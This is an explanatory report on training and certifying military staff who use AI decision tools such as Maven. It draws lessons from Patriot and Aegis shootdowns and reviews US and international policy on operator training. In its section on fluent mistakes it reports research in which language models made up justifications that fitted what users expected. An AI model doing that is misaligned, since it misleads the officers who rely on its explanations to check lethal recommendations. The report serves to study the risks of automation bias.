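# Training and certifying military personnel to use AI decision tools

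## AI decision tools and the errors training is meant to prevent

A military staff is the group of officers and analysts who collect information for a commander, draw up plans and turn the commander's decisions into orders. Armed forces have recently begun giving staffs software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to do part of this work. It identifies vehicles in drone video, summarizes intelligence reports, proposes plans and helps adjudicate wargames, which means deciding the results of the two sides' moves. Users can err by accepting a wrong output or rejecting a correct one, and training is meant to make both errors less common.

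An AI decision tool, formally called an AI decision-support system, analyses data and offers information, predictions or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) excludes software that controls a weapon directly, such as the guidance that steers a missile in the last part of its flight, because it focuses on cases where a person uses the output to make a decision.

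*Beyond Targeting*, a study by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines AI decision tools by six functions. They take in and organise many kinds of data, generate information suited to each user's job, let users build their own displays and reports, automate some of the steps that carry out a decision, share data with other authorised users, and connect to older military systems so that nobody has to retype anything. Examples include Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and the Maven Smart System, the best-known American tool.

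### One request through Maven

Maven is the US military's AI-enabled platform for command and control, or directing forces. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 and first used to search drone video. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over and built the current platform.

Suppose a commander asks the staff to find and strike rocket launchers near a town. Much of the data they need is already in the system. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, fed its version of Maven from 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, search the video and satellite pictures, and each candidate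 appears inside a yellow box on an analyst's screen. The analyst checks the picture and confirms or rejects the label.

The staff then has to determine exactly where the object is, whether the law allows an attack on it, and how it ranks against other targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes this sequence from US Army exercises. If the target passes these checks, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or artillery units that could strike it. An officer compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, and picks one. The chain of command then approves or refuses the request. Once a human approves it, Maven sends the target data and the fire order to the chosen artillery unit, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Surveillance feeds then show what the strike did.

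CSIS bases much of its account on the Pentagon's public demonstrations, which show the system working as intended. Even in these demonstrations, people make several decisions, some easier to check than others. The analyst can compare the yellow box with the picture inside it, but the officer with a ranked list of aircraft cannot check the ranking just by looking at it. The officer has to know what data went into the ranking and whether data such as the fuel figures are still current.

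Staff officers can also ask Maven questions in ordinary language, which are handled by a large language model, an AI model trained on text to answer questions and draft documents. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) cites a Pentagon spokesperson as saying that it summarizes large collections of intelligence reports and drafts possible courses of action, the candidate plans that a staff develops and compares. So the staff that asked about rocket launchers might get, besides the yellow boxes, three paragraphs on what the enemy battery is probably doing and two ways to deal with it.

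*Beyond Targeting* argues that the same approach would be useful in more routine work. Its two case studies are resupplying artillery units with ammunition and preparing the daily plan for air strikes. The plan now takes 72 hours to prepare, partly because planners keep their target lists in spreadsheets and slides that stop matching each other. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to schedule aircraft well, since delivery companies already solve that kind of problem. They leave the choice of weapon for each target to experienced people because they do not expect software to make it reliably.

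### How much the US military uses it

The usual evidence for Maven's value is a comparison of staff sizes. In Probasco's original version, the XVIII Airborne Corps, an army formation that deploys at short notice, used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The corps did this in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that runs from simulations to live fire at practice targets, so the comparison is between peacetime exercises and a war. It includes no rate of wrong targets for either cell.

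Terrill, a contributor to *Military Times*, reports Defense Department officials' claim that Maven helped them find and bomb over 2,000 separate targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the US air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. It also quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, who said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. In the quoted remarks, Mazol does not say how many of the new users had taken a course.

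These counts of targets and accounts don't measure how often staff officers rejected a recommendation or how many of the accepted ones were wrong. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what Maven had produced during the campaign, and neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment on Maven's performance to Al-Monitor (2026).

Speed and small staffs also affect how closely anyone can check. Probasco reports that army leaders hoped firing units would make a thousand decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Nobody has proposed exactly this arrangement, but it illustrates what "a human approves every strike" might mean in practice. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, quotes Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, who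 fears that approval could become a formality.

### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants. Probasco and colleagues describe it in untrained users as the assumption that the system knows best, even against their own judgement. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when an analyst confirms the tool's yellow box around a farm truck because the label reads "launcher". An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it.

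Omission errors are the less obvious of the two, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give an example of how one could arise. A planner needs four cruise missiles of a certain type delivered to a target. The tool finds a squadron with two available F-35s, each able to carry two of the missiles, and two available pilots. The tool can take into account whether those pilots are qualified to use that missile only if somebody has entered that information. A planner who assumes they are qualified because no warning appeared has made an omission error, even though everything on the screen was true. The two researchers also say that such errors can follow when people stop cross-checking because they believe the system already cross-checks everything.

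The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice when it should be followed. An officer who once saw Maven misidentify a truck as a launcher, and then ignores its later detections, may miss real launchers. Trainers want calibrated reliance, in which users accept good advice, reject bad advice, and match their trust to the tool's actual accuracy.

Real incidents rarely fit these terms neatly. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 US raid in Syria during which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, a labourer named Barakat, who said his friends were driving him home from work. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, the software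 correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was in judging it a threat. Calling that error automation bias would require knowing how much the detection influenced the commander's decision.

The cause of the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the 2026 campaign is even less clear. The strike killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, Central Command's preliminary assessment was that US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school, and that it had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Klare nevertheless calls the role of AI unclear, and officials told the *New York Times* that human error was the likelier cause. The two explanations are compatible, because a tool that uses an outdated map will repeat the map's errors unless someone checks how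 old it is.

Advocates answer that people make such mistakes without AI too. Stanley argues, according to Breaking Defense, that humans and machines that check each other will make fewer errors than either would alone. Shabibi says there is no evidence that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Stanley's claim depends on the checking actually happening, and training is meant to make sure it does.

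### Why fluent mistakes are harder to catch

Some faults are easy to see, such as a frozen map or a yellow box on an empty field. Probasco recounts a case in which soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. They could notice the problem because they could check the algorithm's label against the picture.

A false sentence from a language model gives the reader no such help. Suppose a summary of forty intelligence reports includes a claim that an enemy battery moved north on Tuesday, and none of the reports contains it. The sentence has the same grammar, tone and level of detail as the true ones around it. To find the error, someone has to go back to the reports, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Terrill cites officials who say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day, so a staff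 can check only a tiny sample.

Asking the model for its reasons may make matters worse. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which language models made up justifications that fitted what the user expected, not how the model had reached its recommendation. Another study they cite found that such explanations can make users more willing to accept wrong advice. An officer who asks why and gets a plausible reply could therefore become more confident in the recommendation without being better informed.

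Classifiers can attach a high confidence score to a wrong label, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn, and operators generally have no tool yet that alerts them when an output is more likely than usual to be false. The wording of a forecast also matters. Probasco and colleagues contrast "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases in which certain indicators appeared. With the second wording, an officer can at least ask how many past cases there were and whether this one resembles them.

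### Four things that go by the name of training

When an official says that users "have had training", the phrase can cover very different arrangements.

An awareness course teaches general facts about AI, such as what a language model is, why it can produce falsehoods and what automation bias means. It does not test students on using a particular system. An operator course teaches a particular system. On a Maven course, for example, a student would learn to open the map, filter detections and compare strike options. An operator course may not cover the system's typical mistakes, and a person can finish it knowing how to operate the system but still accept all its recommendations.

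Operator certification is a formal record that a person has met a tested standard on a particular system. It requires someone to set the standard and be willing to fail people who don't meet it. CSET researchers have recommended certification for AI decision tools as a partial remedy for automation bias, but their recommendation is not binding.

An access condition is a rule that withholds an account or a function until the user has completed training or passed a test. Its value depends on what that training or test requires. A service that opens accounts to anyone who has clicked through an awareness course has an access condition but no evidence that any user can spot a bad recommendation. A service can also certify some operators and still let their uncertified colleagues log in. Or it can make a course mandatory without making access depend on it, so that a person who skips the course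 is disobeying an order but can still use the software.

All four concern people, while testing and approving the tool is a separate job. Testers run the software under varied conditions, measure how often it errs and decide which uses to allow. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to find flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston and would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Operator training can't fix that, though a well-trained operator might notice it. Approval of the tool also doesn't show a commander whether operators read its output critically. Stanley's statement that his office was diligently testing its algorithms, reported by Breaking Defense, was about the tool rather than the people using it.

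Maven blurs this line somewhat because its users can build their own software inside it. CSIS lists a Palantir feature that lets people who do not write code build and release functions that run on language models. A test of Maven as Palantir delivered it cannot cover functions that users build later. The underlying language model may also change. Maven had relied on Anthropic's Claude, and in 2026 the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude from their work for it. A certificate earned on one model is weaker evidence that an operator can use the next one well, so Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call for retraining both algorithms and people.

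### An invented example: 100 recommendations

A hypothetical example shows why the content of a course matters. A tool gives a staff 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. An accepting staff approves them all. A suspicious staff was taught in its course only that AI makes mistakes. A discerning staff has practised telling good recommendations from bad.

| Staff | Wrong ones rejected (of 10) | Right ones rejected (of 90) | Wrong ones accepted | Total errors |
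|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Suspicious | 6 | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| Discerning | 6 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The suspicious staff makes more errors than the staff that accepts every recommendation, because it rejects six wrong recommendations but also fifteen good ones. In general, a staff makes fewer errors than one that accepts everything only if it rejects more wrong recommendations than right ones.

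The suspicious staff and the discerning staff each catch six of the ten wrong recommendations, so an examiner who showed them only wrong ones would give them the same mark. A test of calibrated reliance therefore has to include correct recommendations too, and count it as an error when a student rejects one.

The total counts all errors equally, but they are seldom equally serious. Approving a strike on the wrong building may kill a family, while rejecting a correct detection may let a launcher escape, or may only take up another ten minutes of an analyst's time. Suppose a wrong acceptance counts *c* times as much as a wrong rejection. The weighted totals are then 10*c* for the accepting staff, 4*c* + 15 for the suspicious staff and 4*c* + 3 for the discerning staff. The suspicious staff does better than the accepting staff once *c* is above 2.5. At *c* = 10 the three totals are 100, 55 and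 43. A commander who thinks wrong strikes are far worse than missed ones could therefore defend a course that only teaches suspicion, if no better course were available. The discerning staff still does better than the suspicious staff at every value of *c*.

The tool's accuracy matters just as much. Suppose bad weather reduces it from being right 90 times in 100 to 60, and each staff still rejects the same proportions of right and wrong advice. The accepting staff now makes 40 errors, the suspicious staff 26 and the discerning staff 18. Suspicion did harm in clear weather but now helps, even when all errors count equally. Users therefore need some idea of how accurate the tool is in their current conditions.

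The table leaves out omission errors because it covers only the hundred recommendations the tool made, so a launcher that the tool never marked with a yellow box is not counted. The example also assumes that someone knows which ten recommendations are wrong, as an instructor who planted them would. A staff at war does not know this when it decides, and it will find out later only if someone records which recommendations it accepted and rejected and then checks what was really there.

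## Patriot and Aegis: what earlier automation taught about crew training

Air-defence crews were deciding whether to accept machine classifications decades before military staffs had Maven, and after several fatal mistakes investigators established the true identity of the aircraft involved. Most of the evidence comes from two American systems. Patriot is the US Army's ground-based missile system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Aegis is the US Navy's shipboard combination of radar, computers and missiles. Unlike an AI decision tool, both can fire without a human command if their crews set them to do so. In most modes, though, a person reads a label on a screen and decides whether to act on it, as a Maven analyst does.

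Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, which the Army built in the early 1970s to destroy nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets, where misidentification is much more likely. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had studied Patriot since the late 1970s. When the Army fielded the system in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode, partly because of his early work. Crews switched it on anyway in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step. Hawley thinks the Army came out of the war with more confidence in automatic mode than the war had justified.

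### A British Tornado and an American F/A-18

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, while a Patriot crew nearby watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado's descent matched the flight profile that Patriot's computer used to recognise anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They queried it through IFF ("identification friend or foe"), the radio exchange in which a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their rules allowed them to do so in self-defence. They fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

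The RAF's board of inquiry named training as one of several contributory factors. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had completed all its training, but the training had concentrated on generic threats and paid too little attention to Iraq's own weapons and to false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Waiting would have been risky, though, because a real anti-radiation missile would have kept coming.

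Much else had gone wrong before the crew saw the symbol. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that every coalition aircraft used. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from other units, not that the computer fired on its own.

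Commanders now wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In early April, radar interference produced a false track, which Patriot reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who controlled several batteries from the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but a ready launcher in automatic mode fires at once, and the first one available did. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley, who doesn't say how much time the director had to stop it, considers this hindsight. He believes both crews did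 what the Army had taught them to do.

The battery's mode when it shot down the Tornado is less clear. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. That fits the British description of a crew deciding within a minute. But Hawley's account suggests that batteries were in automatic mode before and after the Tornado incident, and the British summary does not name the mode. If a person authorised the shot, it was a clear commission error. The F/A-18 incident fits the term less well because the director did not realise that the order would launch anything.

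The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, called Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. Patriot crews wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. Those two shootdowns and the nine missiles make eleven engagements, so 18% of engagements hit a friendly aircraft. A crew responding to an alarm needs the second figure, which depends on how many friendly aircraft are in the sky as well as on how good the software is. The panel concluded that a largely automatic procedure, run by operators who had learned to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for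 this war.

### What the Patriot certificate measured

Patriot crews had to train and pass a test to earn the certificate they needed to join their unit's operational rotation. Most policies for newer AI tools require less. Hawley's complaint is that assessors tested whether a crew carried out its procedures correctly, and units came to treat a smooth drill as proof of readiness. The Army's own board of inquiry similarly criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking.

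Hawley argues that because the computer handles the ordinary tracks, the crew matters mainly when a track is unusual and the computer gets it wrong. Drills train the crew to respond to a label but give them little reason to ask whether it is right. To question a label, an operator has to know how the software classifies tracks and which conditions cause errors. Operators also get less practice at identifying aircraft themselves once the software does it for them. Hawley concludes that more automation usually calls for more training, and writes that a system run by "an inadequately trained crew is a de facto fully automated system." After 1991, however, the Army cut training time and put less experienced people in the crews.

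He proposes hands-on practice with difficult cases, so that operators learn when to trust the system and when to look harder. This takes time, and he complains that the Army moves people to other jobs before they become proficient. He had made much of this argument in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, he recalls, a warrant officer on the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

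The Army changed its training afterwards, though courses did not become much longer. Crews now rehearse incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to query the system to confirm or reject its classification. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the same sort of incident still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when the testers departed from the script. He gives no error rates, so we can't tell from his account how much the new training helped.

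Hawley also doubts that good training would be enough. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how anyone could stay alert through almost 24 hours of boredom to be ready for one minute of panic. Hawley answers that people are very bad at this, and that simulators cannot easily reproduce the extreme situations in which a crew has to step in. Experience may not help either, since a 1998 study cited in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* found experienced pilots more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

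### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed about 290 people. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) records the inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The ship's data tapes preserved what the operators' consoles had displayed, second by second, so his team could compare the crew's reports with what was on their screens.

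The Airbus took off 27 minutes late, at 06:47 GMT, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force shared with airlines. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner climbed steadily inside its air corridor and transmitted the identification code that the control tower had assigned. About three minutes into the flight, an identification operator on the Vincennes saw a different code, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. That code appeared only once and most likely came from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had aimed the query at the airfield, and the equipment kept querying that area, even after the airliner had flown on, until someone moved the setting by hand.

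When the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, another operator, the tactical information coordinator, began reporting, and eventually shouting, that it was descending and gaining speed, although his own display showed it climbing. Investigators never fully explained this, but two Navy medical specialists thought that stress and his certainty that the plane was an F-14 might have led him to perceive the flight pattern he expected in an attack. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the report on without checking the altitude on his own console. Captain Will Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, he decided to fire. The missiles hit the Airbus at 13,500 feet.

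Later writers have credited Aegis with more than this. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that it identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeat the claim and use the case to illustrate algorithm aversion. In their version, the crew rejected the system's correct identification of an airliner.

The official record does not support this. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft" and that identification still depended on human judgement. The crew had marked the track "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone called it an F-14. Aegis had correctly measured the airliner's position, speed and altitude, and had recorded a code consistent with a civil flight. Crowe pointed out that an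 attacker could have used the same kind of code.

Algorithm aversion is a poor description of the accident, because the crew had no machine recommendation to reject. They had good data that they misread or did not look at. If anything, they relied too much on one piece of equipment when they concluded from a single reading that they were facing an F-14, and after that they relied on each other.

The senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist of US Central Command thought the adviser's last report might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered repeated warnings and could have attacked from its actual height. Both men defended the captain's decision to fire.

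### How the Army and the Navy prepared their crews

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare Patriot and Aegis because they offer similar choices. Crews on either system can identify tracks by hand, let the computer identify them and recommend targets, or let it fire unless someone intervenes. The Army and Navy used these choices differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and crews learned to respond fast. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors shared the work of identifying a track and could do it by hand even when the automatic functions were on. Navy instructors also warned students that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty.

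This comparison shows that two services can teach very different habits on similar machines, but it is weak evidence about what the Vincennes crew had learned. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown. When IFF is doubtful, the manual tells the crew to send aircraft to look at the contact, but if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A student could learn from this to distrust the equipment and still fire on an airliner. The comparison also gives no course lengths or pass rates for either service, and a handful of accidents in different wars can't show which service trained people better.

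The Vincennes inquiry gives some detail about qualifications, and its findings suggest that certification does not reliably prevent such errors. Investigators rated the ship's training as satisfactory. Captain Rogers had moved his most experienced air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, leaving the ship's own air-warfare post to an inexperienced officer who had qualified only through on-the-job training. Crist thought this removed a useful double check. But the experienced officer, who was fully qualified and had spent five years on the ship, was the one who failed to look at the altitude. He later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Crist wanted to send him a letter of censure, but the defense secretary withdrew it on Crowe's advice.

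### Training or design?

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) treats failures of this kind as design problems because, it argues, the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. It calls for certification before the military awards a contract, which would certify the system rather than its operators. The Patriot record gives this view some support. Ding (2024), an article on military accidents, cites a 1992 government audit that blamed Patriot's failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, during the Gulf War on a software problem, which operator training could not have repaired.

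The errors of 1988 and 2003 are harder to classify as design or training problems, because each had a possible remedy in both areas. Investigators proposed some of the remedies below, and the rest follow from their accounts.

| Error | Possible design remedy | Possible training remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot labels the Tornado a missile | Narrower criteria and reliable IFF | Practice with false alarms |
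| An order to get ready launches a missile at the F/A-18 | Separate controls for readying and firing | Rehearsing what "ready" does in automatic mode |
| The Vincennes picks up a stray F-14 code | A query area that follows the aircraft | Checking where the query is aimed |
| The Vincennes crew reports a climbing airliner as descending | Altitude trend on the large shared screen | Confirming altitude before telling the captain |

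The design remedies also work for tired and inexperienced crews. Crowe noticed that the large screens on the Vincennes could not display altitude in real time, and he recommended a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The adviser would then have seen this without having to remember to check. Working IFF would have saved the Tornado whatever the Patriot crew had learned, because the board found that a reply would have prevented the system from classifying the aircraft as a missile.

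Militaries don't always make such repairs. The Defense Science Board wrote that IFF had already performed badly in many exercises, and that it could not understand why nobody had found the resolve to fix the problem. Until a faulty system is fixed, the crews who must use it need to know its faults. Hawley agrees that much of the problem lay in design. He blames Patriot's all-or-nothing automatic mode, which gave operators few chances to influence an engagement, and a development process that tested most things too late to change them.

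Hawley's case against drills is convincing for the 2003 incidents, because both the British and the American investigators criticised what the crews had practised. His belief that deeper expertise would produce better decisions is plausible but less well supported. Nobody compared crews with different training on the same false tracks, and the adviser on the Vincennes had the experience Hawley wants operators to have.

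### What carries over to planning tools

Staff officers with an AI planning tool usually have more time than the Patriot crew in the Tornado incident, who had one minute. Planners spend 72 hours on the daily air plan, so they can look things up, ask a colleague or run the question again. Vane's question about vigilance is also less relevant to them because they don't have to watch a quiet screen all night for a single alarm. People approving targets can have much less time. At the pace army leaders hoped for with Maven, each person would have about as long per decision as the Patriot crew had.

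The extra time is useful only if there is something to check. On the Vincennes, a glance at one number would have shown that the report was false. An officer who reads that a proposed course of action will surprise the enemy has no such number. The officer can verify parts of the plan, such as the fuel a convoy needs or the date of the map, but often can't verify the central judgement. Staffs also learn less from the result. Investigators knew within days that the Vincennes had hit an airliner. A plan, however, can fail because of bad weather or succeed despite bad advice, and nobody finds out how a rejected plan would have gone. Hawley wants operators to build trust gradually from experience, which is difficult when they seldom find out whether the tool was right.

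An instructor in an air-defence simulator knows which track is an airliner and can mark a student's answer right or wrong. Planning instructors can put an out-of-date bridge report into the files and see who finds it, but they may have no agreed answer to which of two sound plans is better. A test built on planted errors would measure whether officers check the facts behind a recommendation, but it would leave most of their judgement about the plan untested.

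Hawley's point about certificates applies directly to planning tools. A Maven user who works the controls without a mistake has shown only that they can follow the procedure, as a Patriot crew does when it completes its drill. Users also need to know what each control does. A Patriot director mistakenly thought "ready" meant "prepare", and in Maven an approval can send a fire order to an artillery unit.

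False reports can also spread through a staff, as the descent report did aboard the Vincennes. An operator told the adviser, the adviser told the captain, and nobody checked the altitude again. A wrong sentence in an AI summary can likewise pass from an analyst's notes to a briefing slide, where the commander sees it attributed to the analyst rather than the AI.

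## What rules and policy proposals ask of training

Governments have written some of these lessons into rules, but the binding rules on operator training mostly concern weapons. The text that best fits planning software is a non-binding political promise between states. Researchers, who can't impose requirements, have made the most demanding proposals for testing people.

### Promises between states

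The United States presented the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at an international summit in February 2023. Measure G, one of its ten measures for armed forces that develop or use AI, says that states should train the people who use military AI, and those who approve its use, to understand what the systems can and cannot do, so that they can make sound judgements about using a system in a given situation and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Forty-seven states had endorsed the declaration by November 2023 (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*), and nearly 60 had done so by October 2024 (Kahn and colleagues).

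The measure clearly covers AI decision tools. The Declaration's description of AI includes generating recommendations, and its description of an AI application includes work that stays "purely in the digital realm". The measure therefore applies to a planner who asks Maven for courses of action and to a commander who approves the plan without opening the software.

It is much less clear how a state would show that it had complied. The State Department called the measures "non-legally binding guidelines", according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI*. Endorsing states promise to carry them out and to publish "appropriate information" about how they do so, but the Declaration doesn't assign anyone to inspect the result. It also sets no course length or test, so a state could answer measure G with either an hour's lecture or a six-week course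 and an exam, and in both cases say that its people "sufficiently understand" the systems.

Measure G also explicitly mentions only one of the two errors that training should reduce. Its phrase about appropriate judgements arguably covers the other, algorithm aversion, but a trainer would have to choose to read it that way.

At the United Nations, a group of government experts has been negotiating over lethal autonomous weapons, under a treaty that restricts particular kinds of conventional weapon. Kahn and colleagues quote the group's provisional text of May 2025, which includes a directive to take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". That wording does not mention training, so a state could respond with a course, a better display or a second person who checks each target. The text was a draft, and because it concerns weapons, it has little direct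 bearing on a planning staff.

### Directive 3000.09 and the line around weapons

The main rule in the US military is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds the whole department and covers both autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected.

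For both classes, the armed services must set up training and review it periodically, so that operators and commanders understand how the weapon's autonomy works and what its limits are. The training must reflect realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to interfere. The services must also "certify that operators have been trained" in the weapon's capabilities and in the tactics for using it. This is weaker than certifying the operators themselves, because the directive mentions no exam or pass mark for them. A service could add a test as its proof of training, as the Army did for Patriot crews.

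Many autonomous weapons also need approval before operational use from three senior officials, who must verify that adequate training exists and that operators and commanders use it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are human-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot and Aegis appear to fit that exemption in their usual defensive roles, which leaves the services' own certification as the main check on their crews. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review, including its check on training, in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the services' duty to certify operators.

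None of this applies to systems "that are not weapon systems", so the directive doesn't cover a language model that drafts a supply plan or software that adjudicates a wargame. Maven is harder to classify. The directive lists the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, including identifying potential targets, pointing them out to operators, ranking selected targets and timing the shot. Maven does several of these jobs, but the directive counts them only when a weapon system performs them. A narrow reading would exclude Maven as staff software that sends messages to artillery units, while a broader one would treat software that passes a fire order straight to a launcher as part of the weapon.

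Outsiders can't easily tell which reading the department follows. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has shared little about how it applies the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* raises doubts about whether the current categories are precise enough for new platforms that use AI in new ways.

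If the narrow reading is right, this directive requires certified training for a soldier who fires a homing missile but not for an officer who chose the target from Maven's ranked list, although a mistake by either could kill the same people.

Planning software falls under the department's AI ethics principles, which the defense secretary adopted in 2020 and the directive reprints. Under one of these principles, which applies to all the department's AI, relevant personnel should have "an appropriate understanding of the technology". The principle does not specify a course, an exam or an account.

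### Orders from the White House and Congress

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. The 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could put US troops and allies at risk. He asked what safeguards would accompany any revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

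The same memorandum contains the broadest American training order for AI users. It gave Hegseth and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop and implement an "AI for National Security Curriculum". Relevant personnel are to learn to use AI systems in line with official guidance and to keep up with what the newest systems can and can't do. The order covers the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies and makes no exception for planning software, so it could well include Maven users. But the two officials decide who counts as relevant. The memorandum also doesn't require an exam or make access to AI systems conditional on training, so an awareness course might satisfy it.

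Other parts of the memorandum would make an access condition harder to defend. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to give national security staff the most advanced models "without delay". An official who wanted to withhold Maven accounts until users passed a test would have to argue that the test was a necessary barrier. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The Pentagon had already moved that way in January with three memoranda that Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as an "AI-first" programme at wartime speed.

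Congress has also imposed a training duty, but it concerns cybersecurity. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025), part of the annual defence authorization act, requires the Pentagon to update the cybersecurity training that all military and civilian personnel must take. By 18 December 2026, that training must cover the cybersecurity problems that AI creates. A lesson on keeping secret documents out of a public chatbot would meet the requirement, but it would not help anyone notice a false sentence in an intelligence summary.

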